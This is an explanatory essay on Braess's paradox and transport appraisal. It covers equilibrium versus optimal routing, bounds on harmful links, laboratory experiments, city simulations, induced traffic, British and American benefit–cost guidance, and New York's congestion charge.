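Drivers go through either U or V. Both routes have one variable road and one fixed road, so half the drivers take each route and everyone travels for 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 hours.

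Suppose the city now opens a link from U to V that takes no time, however many drivers use it. The first driver to use it reaches U in half an hour, crosses to V, and reaches the destination half an hour later. The trip takes one hour instead of an hour and a half, so others follow. Once a fraction z of the drivers have switched, in equal numbers from the two old routes, each variable road carries (1 + z)/2 of the traffic. The new route then takes 1 + z hours, and each old route takes (3 + z)/2 hours.

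| Share of drivers on the new route | New route (hours) | Old routes (hours) | Average (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 1/2 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| 3/4 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The early switchers save time but slow everyone else down. Once half the drivers have switched, the new route takes as long as the trip took before the link opened, and after that every driver is worse off than before. But the old routes are even slower, so drivers keep switching until nobody is left on them.

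Everyone then travels for two hours. A driver who went back to an old route would still spend an hour on a crowded variable road and an hour on a fixed one, saving nothing. If half the drivers agreed to go back to their old routes, their trips would take 1.75 hours, but each of them could then save another 15 minutes by breaking the agreement.

### Every benchmark for travel time gives the same verdict

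Opening the link raises the total, the average and the longest travel time by a third. Unfairness stays at 1. No driver gains, so, unlike on Wardrop's two routes, there is no need to weigh one person's time against another's.

The best possible flow is unchanged, since a planner would leave the new link empty and keep everyone's journey at an hour and a half. But the link changes the equilibrium, which minimises Beckmann's function rather than total travel time. A new link can never raise the minimum of Beckmann's function, because the old flow is still available. Here the minimum falls from 1.25 to 1, while total travel time at equilibrium rises from 1.5 to 2. On his personal web page, *Prof. Dr. Dietrich Braess*, Braess calls the result "not a real paradox" and attributes it to the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum.

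The travel times are the same as on two copies of Pigou's roads placed end to end, where drivers could save half an hour if each used one short road and one long road. Closing the link in Braess's network forces drivers to take turns this way, which they would not keep doing by themselves.

A toll on the link equivalent to half an hour of travel time would have the same effect, and would raise no money because nobody would use the link. Marginal-cost tolls on the two variable roads would also keep drivers off the link, but every driver would then pay the equivalent of half an hour on top of an hour and a half of driving. Without a refund, drivers would be no better off than with the link open and no tolls.

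### Only at some levels of traffic

In Braess's example, six drivers travel between two points. Two roads take 10x minutes with x drivers on them, the other two take 50 + x, and the new link takes 10 + x. Each trip takes 83 minutes without the link. When the link is added, two drivers take each of the three routes and every trip takes 92 minutes, 11% longer.

Whether the new link slows drivers depends on how many there are. With demand d, the trip takes 50 + 5.5d minutes if the link is closed. When traffic is light, everyone uses the link and takes 10 + 21d minutes, which is quicker as long as d is below 2.58. When d is above 8.89, the variable roads are so crowded that a route using both of them is slower than either old route, and the link stays empty. The link slows drivers only when d is between those two values, a range that Nagurney and Nagurney credit to Pas and Principio. They add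 that Anna Nagurney later proved, for networks in general, that the paradox disappears once demand is high enough. A new road could therefore help drivers at night, delay them in the morning rush and make no difference when traffic is heaviest.

### How much harm new links can do

The equilibrium without a link is still a feasible flow after the link opens, because everyone could keep to their old routes. Its longest journey is therefore at least as long as the longest journey in a min-max flow of the enlarged network, and so

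travel time with the link / travel time without it ≤ price of anarchy for the longest journey

When all drivers share one origin and one destination, the bounds on the price of anarchy also limit how much new roads can slow them. If travel times are affine functions of flow, new roads can make the trip at most a third longer, however many the city builds, and Braess's network reaches that limit with one new road. If travel times follow the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the trip can become at most 7.5% longer, provided that no road carries more than its capacity at the equilibrium with the new roads.

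A network can have a high price of anarchy even if none of its links is harmful. In the chains of two-road stages that reach the n − 1 bound for n junctions, no closure would shorten anyone's trip.

If the variable roads in Braess's network take xᵖ hours, the trip takes 1 + (1/2)ᵖ hours without the link and two hours with it. The ratio of the second time to the first is 1.88 when p = 4 and approaches 2 as p grows. Lin and colleagues proved that closing one link cannot cut the travel time by more than a factor of 2 in any network with one origin and one destination, whatever the travel-time functions. To apply their argument to Braess's network, let T be the travel time with the link open and T′ the travel time with it closed, and suppose that T is larger.

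1. Drivers who use the link reach U before V. Reaching U therefore takes no longer than reaching V, which in turn takes no longer than the direct road from the origin to V.
2. From U, any driver could take the direct road to the destination. So T is at most the time on the road from the origin to V plus the time on the road from U to the destination.
3. In the harmful case, closing the link pushes traffic onto those two roads, so neither gets any quicker. Each is now part of a route in use, and takes at most T′.
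4. T is therefore at most 2T′.

Closing c links can cut the travel time by at most a factor of c + 1. Roughgarden describes a network that reaches this limit for each c. The one for c = 2 has six junctions: the origin, U1, U2, V1, V2 and the destination. Two units of traffic make the trip.

- Three roads always take an hour: U1 to the destination, U2 to V1, and the origin to V2.
- Four roads take no time until they carry more than two-thirds of a unit. With a full unit, origin–U1 and V2–destination take two hours, while origin–U2 and V1–destination take one.
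- Two links, U1–V1 and U2–V2, take no time at any flow.

| Route | Traffic, links open | Hours | Traffic, links closed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin–U1–V1–destination | 1 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | – | – |
| Origin–U2–V2–destination | 1 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | – | – |
| Origin–U1–destination | 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2/3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Origin–U2–V1–destination | 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2/3 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Origin–V2–destination | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2/3 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

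Closing the two free links spreads the same traffic over three routes instead of two, which is just enough to keep every variable road clear.

With two origin–destination pairs, a single link can lengthen journeys far more. In the 36-junction network, one group of drivers travels for 378 hours and the other for 610. Lin and colleagues show that closing one link would cut those times to one hour for the first group and zero for the second. Opening the link diverts half of the first group, which leads a quarter of the second group to take a short cut, and so on through the network, with each diversion half the size of the last. The travel-time functions are unrealistically steep, but the example rules out any general limit like c + 1 for a city, where drivers have many origins and destinations.

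### Which networks are immune

Braess's network has two parallel paths and a link between their midpoints, a shape electrical engineers call a Wheatstone bridge. Milchtaich proved that with one origin–destination pair and identical drivers, the paradox can occur only in networks that contain this shape. Networks without it are series-parallel, meaning their pieces are joined only end to end or side by side.

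Closing a road in a series-parallel network cannot shorten the trip, because rerouting the same traffic always leaves some complete route on which no road has lost traffic. Where two pieces of the network lie side by side, at least one must carry as much traffic as before. Where they lie end to end, the same traffic passes through both. Following the pieces that lost no traffic down to single roads gives such a route, and it is in use after the closure. That route was no slower before the closure, so the trip was no longer then either. In Braess's network, closing the link adds traffic to the road from the origin to V and the road from U to the destination, but no route uses both.

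A network is immune to the paradox if no two sensible routes for a trip use the same street in opposite directions. Two adjacent city blocks fail this test for a trip between opposite corners, because drivers could sensibly take the street between the blocks in either direction. Few real street networks will therefore be immune. But a network that fails the test has the paradox only for some travel-time functions, which may not include those of its actual streets.

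The theorem covers roads that get slower as well as roads that close. In Milchtaich's example, every driver takes three fast roads, including the link across the middle, and the trip lasts 21 minutes. If the link deteriorates until it is as slow as the alternatives, drivers abandon it and every trip takes 20 minutes, so repairing the link would make every trip a minute longer.

Immunity doesn't cover banned turns or drivers with different preferences. The seaside town with two beaches has a series-parallel network, yet a rule against going to the North Beach on both days would lower everybody's cost from 4 to 3.5. A heavy charge for the North Beach that applied to half the visitors on Saturday and the other half on Sunday would have the same effect. If drivers can differ in this way, a network is immune only if every route has at least one link of its own.

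### Why harmful links are hard to find

A planner can easily check one link by deleting it from the model and recomputing the equilibrium. But closures may help only in combination, and Boston's 246 principal road links, for example, can form about 10⁷⁴ combinations.

Roughgarden reports that there is probably no efficient way to find the best roads to close. Even with one origin–destination pair and affine travel times, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks that no closure would improve from networks where the right closures would cut the trip from two hours to an hour and a half. The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, that of deciding whether a network has a route from A to B and a route from C to D that share no junction.

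The puzzle becomes a traffic problem if its streets take no time and four roads connect it to an origin and a destination. The road from the origin to A takes an hour, and the road from the origin to C takes x hours. The road from B to the destination takes x hours, and the road from D to the destination takes an hour. If the two separate routes exist, the city can close every other street, and drivers split evenly between the routes, so each trip takes an hour and a half. If the routes have to meet somewhere, drivers can cross from C to B at that junction and use both variable roads, as in Braess's network, and every trip takes two hours. A city that could always find its best closures could therefore solve the puzzle.

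With affine travel times, leaving every road open makes travel times at most a third longer than they would be under the best set of closures. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better bound unless P = NP. As with min-max flows, this hardness result is about the worst case, and the problem may be easier for an ordinary city.

Theoretical results differ on how common harmful links are. Nagurney and Nagurney cite a 1983 analysis by Steinberg and Zangwill, which concluded that the paradox is about as likely to occur as not. Valiant and Roughgarden later found that in large random networks with affine travel times, the probability that closing some links would help approaches 1 as the network grows. However, real streets are not laid out at random, and a large network has so many possible closures that it would be surprising if none helped.

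### Experiments with paid drivers

The prediction that people will crowd onto a harmful link is easy to test in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the travel times and the number of drivers. In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) had groups choose routes repeatedly for money. Their first experiment used Braess's network with 18 drivers. Using a variable road cost each driver 10 units times the number of drivers on it, and using a fixed road cost 210 units. At equilibrium, each driver's trip costs 300 units without the free link and 360 with it. Groups played 40 rounds on each network. When the link was available, they slowly converged on the route through it, even though their earnings fell sharply. The order in which they played the two networks made no difference.

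Players may be able to work out the paradox in a network with only two or three routes. In *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, Gisches and Rapoport (2010) therefore used a network with four routes, or six when two free links were added. Ten groups of 18 students each played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without, so nobody had used the better network before the worse one. In half the groups, players saw everyone's choices after each round. In the other half, they saw only how many people had chosen the same route as they had.

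| | Equilibrium | Full information | Own route only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers on the new routes, of 18 | 18 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Cost per driver, links open | 240 | 236 | 235 |
| Cost per driver, links closed | 190 | 199 | 195 |

The table gives averages for the last ten rounds on each network. The links raised costs by 18% with full information and 20% without, less than the predicted 26%. Over all 60 rounds with the links open, groups that saw only their own route earned 11% more than groups with full information, mainly because they took longer to find the harmful routes.

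Earnings fall by a larger proportion than costs rise because of the experiment's design. Each player received 290 units per round and kept whatever was left after travel, so raising the travel cost from 190 to 240 halves the predicted payoff, from 100 to 50.

Other teams have found the effect too. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009), in *Network architecture and traffic flows*, report that payoffs fell as the theory predicts, although route choices departed from equilibrium in some systematic ways. Mark, Seale and colleagues (2017), in *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities*, report that a new link raised the average player's cost by 37%. This exceeds the one-third limit for affine travel times, which does not apply here because the network also had links that players benefited from sharing.

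These experiments are good evidence that people behave as the model assumes, even when it costs them money. They cannot show whether any city has a link with the travel times and traffic needed to produce the paradox, because the experimenters chose both.

### Simulated closures in three cities

Youn and colleagues looked for such links in their models of Boston, London and New York by removing each principal road link in turn and recomputing the equilibrium.

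| City | Vehicles per hour | Links tested | Harmful links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 10,000 | 246 | 6 |
| London | 10,000 | 217 | 7 |
| New York | 18,000 | 319 | 12 |

In each city, 2 to 4% of the links slowed traffic, and closing any other link either lengthened journeys or made no difference. The study gives the number of harmful links but not the time each closure would save.

The study's conditions made it more likely to find links whose closure would reduce delays. Its models used the same single origin–destination pair and steep travel-time functions that probably inflated its estimates of lost time, and the Boston test used the traffic volume at which the price of anarchy was highest. Youn and colleagues acknowledge that other start and end points could give a different list of links, and that the results need extending to many trips at once. This is a serious limitation for anyone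 who wants to close a street, because a link that delays drivers from Harvard Square to Boston Common may be useful to drivers making other trips.

### Stuttgart, 42nd Street and Seoul

Popular accounts of the paradox usually mention a few real streets whose closure seemed to speed up traffic. Faster traffic alone is not enough to identify the paradox, because some people may have cancelled their trips, travelled at another time or taken the train, and others may have moved to roads that nobody was measuring.

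In principle, the number of trips could help tell these explanations apart. Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, modelled Braess's original network with demand that falls as the trip gets slower. Adding the link raised the travel time from 70.1 to 80.0 and cut demand from 3.66 to 3.33. Closing it would reverse both changes, so trips would be faster and more people would drive. If traffic speeds up after a closure but trips disappear, the improvement therefore looks more like the ordinary effect of having fewer cars on the road. Good evidence for the paradox would be shorter door-to-door travel times across the whole affected area, with at least as many people driving.

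None of the usual cases comes with data of that kind. Gisches and Rapoport call the field evidence mostly anecdotal.

The Stuttgart story goes back to Knödel, whose seminar prompted Braess's paper. Nagurney and Nagurney repeat a version in which the city added a street to ease traffic in the centre, congestion got worse, and traffic improved when the authorities closed the street again. But Gisches and Rapoport trace a milder version to a 1970 article by J. D. Murchland, according to which Knödel noted only that major road improvements in the centre failed to bring the expected benefits. The extra traffic that a new road attracts could easily explain such a result. Neither version includes trip counts or measured journey times.

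New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day on 22 April 1990, and *The New York Times* reported that the expected traffic jam never came and that traffic flow improved. That day was a Sunday, so comparing it with the street's usual weekday congestion would be misleading. A one-day closure also gives people an easy reason to stay away, so the fact that drivers coped doesn't show what they would have done if the street had stayed closed and they had still needed to get to work.

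Seoul had two longer closures. Nagurney and Nagurney report that traffic improved in 1999 when the city shut one of its three main tunnels for maintenance, and again after it demolished the Cheonggye expressway, a major motorway into the centre, and replaced it with a park. A permanent closure is a better test than a single Sunday because drivers have time to settle into new habits. But the account includes no figures for trips or journey times before and after either closure. Seoul also overhauled its bus network in 2004, during the work on the expressway site, which gave some drivers a good reason to leave their cars at home.

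## How the benchmark changes the verdict on a road scheme

To appraise a new road, a planner has to predict how drivers will use it and then decide whether the result is an improvement. The prediction needs an assumption about behaviour, usually user equilibrium, and the decision needs a benchmark, such as total travel time. People easily confuse the assumption with the benchmark because the system optimum can be used as either. It is a traffic pattern that someone might predict, and it is also the pattern that minimises total travel time.

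*Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* separates the choice of behavioural assumption from the choice of measure. It treats the equilibrium and the optimum as rival assumptions about behaviour and scores each by three measures of congestion, any of which can be used with either assumption. Boyles and colleagues mention emissions, toll revenue and maintenance needs among the other results a planner may want from a forecast, but deciding to look at emissions, for example, does not change which road anyone takes.

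### Forecasting by equilibrium or by optimum

In Britain, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* settles the first choice by requiring forecasts of this static kind to use an equilibrium that follows Wardrop's first criterion, with generalised cost in place of time. Modellers must run the calculation until flows and costs balance.

A forecast that assumed optimal routing could never detect a harmful road. After a new link opens, every flow that was feasible before is still feasible, because everyone could ignore the link. The planner therefore has all the old options and some new ones, and the lowest total travel time among them cannot be higher than before. The same argument covers the lowest possible maximum, and any other benchmark that an empty link leaves unchanged. (It assumes that the number of drivers is fixed and that the new link takes no space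 or green time from existing roads.)

When the free link opens in Braess's network, a forecast that assumes optimal routing shows no change, while one that assumes user equilibrium correctly shows every trip getting slower.

Even when a new road does no harm, a forecast that assumes optimal routing can predict time savings that drivers will not get. Suppose only the long road in Pigou's example exists, so everyone travels for an hour, and the city then builds the short one. At equilibrium everyone moves to the short road and still travels for an hour. Under optimal routing the average trip would take 45 minutes, so a planner who assumed it would report an average saving of 15 minutes per driver.

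The error can also understate a scheme's benefit. If both roads already exist and the city improves the long one so that it takes 50 minutes, the equilibrium time falls by ten minutes, from 60 to 50. The optimal average falls by only 5.4 minutes, from 45 to 39.6, so a forecast based on the optimum would miss almost half of the benefit.

Optimal routing is the right assumption if a toll or a traffic controller will keep drivers at the optimum both with and without the scheme. Otherwise a planner can still use total travel time as the benchmark, but should calculate it for the equilibrium.

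### A connector that helps 900 drivers and delays 100

With a single origin–destination pair and a fixed number of drivers, total and maximum travel time at equilibrium always rise or fall together. Every driver takes the same time T, so the maximum is T and the total is T multiplied by the number of drivers. With several pairs, the total and the maximum can move in opposite directions.

Suppose 900 drivers travel to a city from a suburb, on a road that always takes 30 minutes. Another 100 come from a village. They spend 25 minutes on a country road and then take a link into the city that takes 10 + x minutes, where x is the number of drivers using it, in hundreds. With only the village drivers on it, the link takes 11 minutes, so their trip takes 36.

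The city now builds a free connector from the suburb to the start of that link, and crossing it takes no time. All 900 suburban drivers switch to the link, which then carries 1,000 drivers and takes 20 minutes. The suburban trip falls from 30 minutes to 20, while the village trip rises from 36 to 45. The middle column of the table shows what would happen if the city let only 400 suburban drivers use the connector.

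| | Connector closed | Open to 400 suburban drivers | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban trip (minutes) | 30 | 15 for 400 drivers, 30 for 500 | 20 |
| Village trip (minutes) | 36 | 40 | 45 |
| Average (minutes) | 30.6 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| Longest (minutes) | 36 | 40 | 45 |

The connector cuts average travel time by more than a quarter but lengthens the longest journey by a quarter. Better routing cannot lower the average further, because the new equilibrium is the system optimum. An extra driver on the link adds 10 + 2x minutes to total travel time, which is 30 minutes when x is 10, the same as on the suburban road. Sending drivers back to the old road would therefore raise the total.

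With the connector open, the price of anarchy for total travel time is 1. For the longest journey it is 45/36, or 1.25, because a planner could keep that journey at 36 minutes by leaving the connector empty. An optimal-routing forecast would give the same travel times as the equilibrium forecast, both before and after the connector opens. The verdict in this example therefore depends on the benchmark and not on the forecast, the reverse of Braess's network.

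Unfairness compares only drivers making the same trip, so it stays at 1 even though each village driver has lost nine minutes.

Limiting the longest journey to 40 minutes would keep 69% of the saving in average time. But the city would have to control who uses the connector, and unfairness among the suburban drivers would rise to 2, because some would travel for 15 minutes and others for 30.

The winners could also compensate the losers. The suburban drivers save 9,000 minutes in total and the village drivers lose 900. If everyone values time equally, a connector toll equal to the value of one minute would raise enough to pay each village driver the value of nine minutes. The suburban drivers would still use the connector, since 20 minutes plus the toll is far better than 30 minutes. Nobody would then be worse off overall, but the longest journey would still take 45 minutes. The payment would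 not satisfy someone who cares about that journey because a village driver may need to reach a hospital.

### When a faster road attracts more drivers

So far the number of drivers has been fixed. Suppose instead that a road improvement shortens a trip from 30 minutes to 25, and the number of drivers making it rises from 1,000 to 1,300.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput (trips) | 1,000 | 1,300 |
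| Longest journey (minutes) | 30 | 25 |
| Total travel time (driver-minutes) | 30,000 | 32,500 |

The scheme has increased throughput and shortened the longest journey. It has also increased total travel time, although every existing driver arrives sooner and the 300 new drivers chose to come. Total travel time and the longest journey time can now move in opposite directions, even when all drivers make the same trip.

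Average travel time falls here, but it can be misleading in other cases. If a scheme attracted 1,000 new ten-minute trips and left 1,000 existing trips at 30 minutes, the average would fall from 30 minutes to 20 even though no journey became faster.

Economists instead use consumer surplus, the value a person gets from something beyond what they give up for it. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025) gives the example of someone who would make a trip only if it took no more than 20 minutes. If the trip takes 15 minutes, the surplus is five minutes, and a scheme that cuts the trip to 12 minutes adds three more.

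In the larger example, each of the 1,000 existing drivers gains five minutes, or 5,000 driver-minutes. The 300 new drivers gain less. They stayed away when the trip took 30 minutes and came when it took 25, so the longest trip each would accept is between 25 and 30 minutes. If those limits are evenly spread, the new drivers gain 2.5 minutes each on average, or 750 driver-minutes. The total gain is 5,750 driver-minutes.

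The general formula, which the Department for Transport builds into its appraisal software, is the "rule of a half":

gain = ½ × (T₀ + T₁) × (P₀ − P₁)

T₀ and T₁ are the numbers of trips before and after, and P₀ and P₁ are the costs per trip. In a network, analysts apply the formula to each origin–destination pair and each form of transport, then add up the results. When the number of trips does not change, the formula gives exactly the fall in total travel time, which for the connector is 9,000 − 900 = 8,100 driver-minutes. Consumer surplus is therefore a natural way to extend the total-time benchmark to variable demand, and like that benchmark it does not depend on who gains.

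The half comes from assuming the demand curve is a straight line. If demand falls steeply at first and then levels off as the cost rises, the rule overstates the gain. The error is small for small changes, and for large ones the guidance recommends calculating the gain in several steps. The rule doesn't work for something like a first tram line, because there is no earlier cost to compare with.

### Delay caused by the new drivers

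Traffic that appears because of a road improvement is called induced traffic. Ignoring it usually makes the improvement look better than it is, even though the new drivers benefit.

Suppose the improved road would take only 20 minutes with the original 1,000 drivers. An appraisal with fixed demand would predict a gain of 10,000 driver-minutes, compared with the actual 5,750. The 300 new drivers gain 750 driver-minutes, but they slow the original drivers by five minutes each, a loss of 5,000.

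In *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a review for Britain's transport department, Goodwin (2026) reports that such a result is typical. In 1994 an official advisory committee that included Goodwin found that the extra delay to others was usually much greater than the benefit to the new traffic. There would be no such delay on a road that is uncongested and stays that way, but Goodwin considers such roads rare. Noise, pollution and collisions do further harm, partly to people who do not drive.

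If traffic is growing anyway, rising congestion in the base case, without the new road, would put some people off driving. An appraisal with fixed demand leaves this out, so it exaggerates how bad traffic would be without the road as well as how good it would be with it.

### How induced traffic differs from Braess's paradox

People often cite induced traffic and Braess's paradox together to explain why new roads disappoint, but the two work differently and have opposite effects on drivers' welfare.

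In Braess's paradox, every journey gets longer, so drivers lose consumer surplus, and demand falls if it responds at all. With induced traffic, journeys get shorter, though by less than in a fixed-demand forecast, and more people travel, so drivers as a group gain.

In a model with one road and a given demand curve, induced traffic cannot make the journey longer than it was before the improvement. New drivers come only because the trip has become quicker or cheaper, so they would have no reason to come if they pushed the time back above the original 30 minutes. When a widened road ends up both busier and slower than before, something else must also have changed, such as growth in incomes or population.

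Public transport provides another possible explanation. Suppose a car trip and a train trip both take 40 minutes, and people switch freely to whichever is faster. A wider road attracts some of the train passengers. The operator loses revenue and runs fewer trains, so the train trip, including the wait, takes 45 minutes. Passengers keep switching to cars until the car trip also takes 45 minutes. This is the Downs–Thomson paradox, named after Anthony Downs and John Michael Thomson. As in Braess's paradox, everyone's journey is slower, but here the cause is a worse train service. An appraisal that modelled only the roads would leave this effect out.

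### Evidence on induced traffic

Goodwin cites a 1938 report for the Ministry of Transport, which found that London's Great West Road, opened in 1925, immediately carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route had. Traffic on the old route did not fall. The report presented this as proof that new roads create new traffic, but car ownership was growing fast at the time, so we cannot tell from the count how much of the increase the road caused.

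In 1968 the ministry estimated that induced traffic would raise volumes on large schemes 5 to 25% above the normal forecast. About a decade later it decided that new capacity did not materially affect traffic volume, except in special cases such as estuary crossings. Goodwin knows of no published evidence for that decision. For much of the 1980s and early 1990s, appraisals of major roads normally left induced traffic out. The 1994 committee reviewed the evidence again and concluded that induced traffic was real.

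Induced traffic is hard to measure after a road opens, because nobody can observe how much traffic there would have been without the road. From about 2002 to 2024, the official evaluations of England's major road schemes compared traffic after opening with the original forecast. Goodwin argues that this comparison hid induced traffic, because official forecasts had been overestimating national traffic growth since 1989.

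Suppose a road carries 100 vehicles a minute, planners forecast that this will grow to 120 without any induced traffic, and the count after the improvement is 118. Compared with the forecast, the improvement seems to have induced no traffic. But if traffic on similar unimproved roads grew only to 105, the improvement probably added 13 vehicles a minute. The same reasoning casts some doubt on the ministry's range of 5 to 25%, which was also measured against a forecast.

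Comparing improved roads with similar unimproved ones is better, and evaluations that did so have found more induced traffic. National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major roads, adopted this approach in principle in 2024, but Goodwin found its effects in only some of the reports published in February 2026. But if the improved road draws vehicles from the roads in the comparison group, the method will count diverted traffic as new.

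The answer also depends on when traffic is counted. Induced traffic is usually greater five or ten years after a road opens than after one, since people take longer to change jobs or homes than to change route. Equilibrium models do not show how long these changes take.

The evidence that induced traffic exists is therefore strong, but estimates of its size for any particular road are much less certain. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M2.1 Variable Demand Modelling* warns that changes in demand can alter the case for a scheme of any size, because a small scheme has small benefits as well as small effects on traffic. Yet it generally assumes that total freight traffic is fixed. Goodwin calls that assumption untenable, since firms can move warehouses and reorganise deliveries when roads get faster.

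Goodwin also objects to how some appraisals treat new housing. Promoters may claim that a road will "unlock" a development, but then attribute the traffic from the new homes to the local plan instead of the road. The appraisal then counts the benefit of the homes but not the congestion their traffic causes.

### What official appraisals add up

The British method compares two forecasts, one with the scheme and one without. Under the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.1 Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026), analysts normally count effects up to 60 years after opening and convert as many as possible into money. They reduce future amounts by 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and by 3% a year after that, because people prefer to receive benefits sooner.

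For most schemes, the main result is a benefit–cost ratio, which divides the total benefits by the cost to the public budget for transport. The total normally includes travellers' time savings, collisions, noise, air quality and greenhouse gases. Analysts report reliability and wider economic effects separately because the evidence behind their values is weaker. They describe effects on affordability, access to services and the landscape without pricing them. None of these items measures the longest journey, so a scheme like the connector could score very well.

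Two measures built from the same figures can also disagree. In one of the guidance's examples, two options each cost £10 million. Option A saves time worth £50 million and cuts greenhouse gas emissions by an amount worth £10 million. Option B saves time worth £100 million but increases emissions by the same amount. If an analyst counts the extra emissions as a cost, Option A has the higher ratio of benefits to costs, 6 against 5. If the analyst subtracts them from the benefits, Option B has the higher ratio, 9 against 6. The department requires the second method, which agrees with the net present value (benefits minus costs) of £80 million for Option B and £50 million for Option A.

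The guidance requires forecasts for at least two future years, and analysts estimate the effects in the years between. These estimates could miss a case of Braess's paradox, which occurs only at some levels of traffic. In Braess's own example, forecasts for a year with two drivers and a later year with ten would show a benefit in the first and no effect in the second. The estimates for the years between would then show a slowly shrinking benefit, even though the new road would make journeys worse for much of that time.

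The American approach is similar. The US Department of Transportation (2024) gives applicants to its discretionary grant programmes guidance that uses standard values for travel time savings and for preventing deaths. The department's presentation *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) sets out the steps for applicants, who convert the expected effects into money, discount them, calculate the benefit–cost ratio and then consider any benefits they could not quantify.

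Appraisers who put a price on time must decide whose time is worth more. Using each person's own valuation would favour roads in rich areas. British appraisals use average values for non-work trips. Goodwin notes that a national average values a rich driver's hour at less than that driver would pay to save it, and a poor driver's hour at more.

### Winners and losers

The benefit–cost ratio does not show who gains, so British analysts must also report how the effects are distributed. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A4.2 Distributional Impact Appraisal* (2024) covers eight kinds of effect, including travellers' benefits, noise, collisions and affordability. For travellers' benefits, analysts usually sort areas into five groups by income deprivation and compare each group's share of the benefits with its share of the population.

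In an example from the guidance, a scheme brings benefits of £273.5 million. The most deprived group has 22% of the population and gets 15% of the benefits, while the least deprived has 10% of the population and gets 22% of the benefits. Both results count as beneficial under the guidance, but the most deprived group gets one tick and the least deprived gets three. According to the guidance, a group can gain in absolute terms and still end up relatively worse off.

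However, analysts add up gains and losses within each income group before reporting them. If the suburb and the village in the connector example had similar incomes, they would fall into the same group, and the table would show only a net gain of 8,100 driver-minutes. The village's loss would appear only if most of its drivers were in a different group from the suburb's. The table is designed to reveal unfairness between rich and poor, so it can easily miss a large loss to a few people in one place. The department also asks for a breakdown by size of time change and trip length, which would be more likely to reveal the village's nine-minute delays.

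Analysts can also give more weight to some people's gains. A technical paper from the Department for Transport quotes the Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book, which allows analysts to place a higher social value on financial benefits to poorer households. Analysts who use such weights should show the weighted and unweighted results side by side.

Giving more weight to the village drivers' losses could reverse the verdict on the connector. The suburban drivers gain ten times as much in total as the village drivers lose, so each minute lost in the village would have to count for more than ten minutes saved in the suburb. A planner who cared only about the worst-off would reject the connector whatever the ratio of gains to losses.

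### New York's congestion charge

On 5 January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street at busy times. The revenue goes to public transport. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme, reported that about a tenth fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year than it would have expected without the charge.

In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook and colleagues (2025) measured speeds instead, using Google Maps data. They compared New York with other American cities to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. Speeds inside the zone rose by more than a tenth. Traffic also sped up on roads outside the zone that drivers often use to get there, which is evidence that the charge did not simply move congestion elsewhere.

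A fall in traffic counts as a success here, whereas the promoters of a new road would welcome a rise, but neither is a benefit in itself. People who stopped driving into Manhattan may have lost trips they valued or found the subway almost as good, and a vehicle count does not show which.

Speed is a more direct measure of what drivers gain, and its average is easier to estimate than that of journey time. Wardrop found that journey times on main roads in central London had a long tail of very slow trips, while speeds were more evenly spread. Estimating average speed to a given accuracy therefore took about 60% as many test runs as estimating average journey time.

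Average speed can mean either the average of the speeds of vehicles passing a point or the length of the road divided by the average time taken to drive it. On Western Avenue in Greenford, Wardrop calculated 33.5 miles per hour by the first method and 30.1 by the second for the same traffic. The difference is about as large as the effect of New York's charge, so changing methods between the "before" and "after" measurements could make such an effect appear where there was none, or hide a real one.

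An evaluation based on consumer surplus would also have to count the $9 charge. In an invented case, the charge saves each driver six minutes, drivers value an hour at $30, and the number of trips falls from 1,000 to 900. The time saved is worth $3, so the cost of a trip rises by $6. By the rule of a half, drivers lose ½ × (1,000 + 900) × $6, or $5,700. The city collects 900 × $9, or $8,100, which leaves a net gain of $2,400 before counting any benefit to bus passengers or reduction in pollution.

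With those figures, drivers as a group are worse off unless they get enough of the revenue back, for example through better trains that they use. The time saved would be worth more than the charge only to someone who valued an hour at more than $90. A plumber who charges that much and drives between jobs might well gain, while a commuter on an ordinary wage probably would not.
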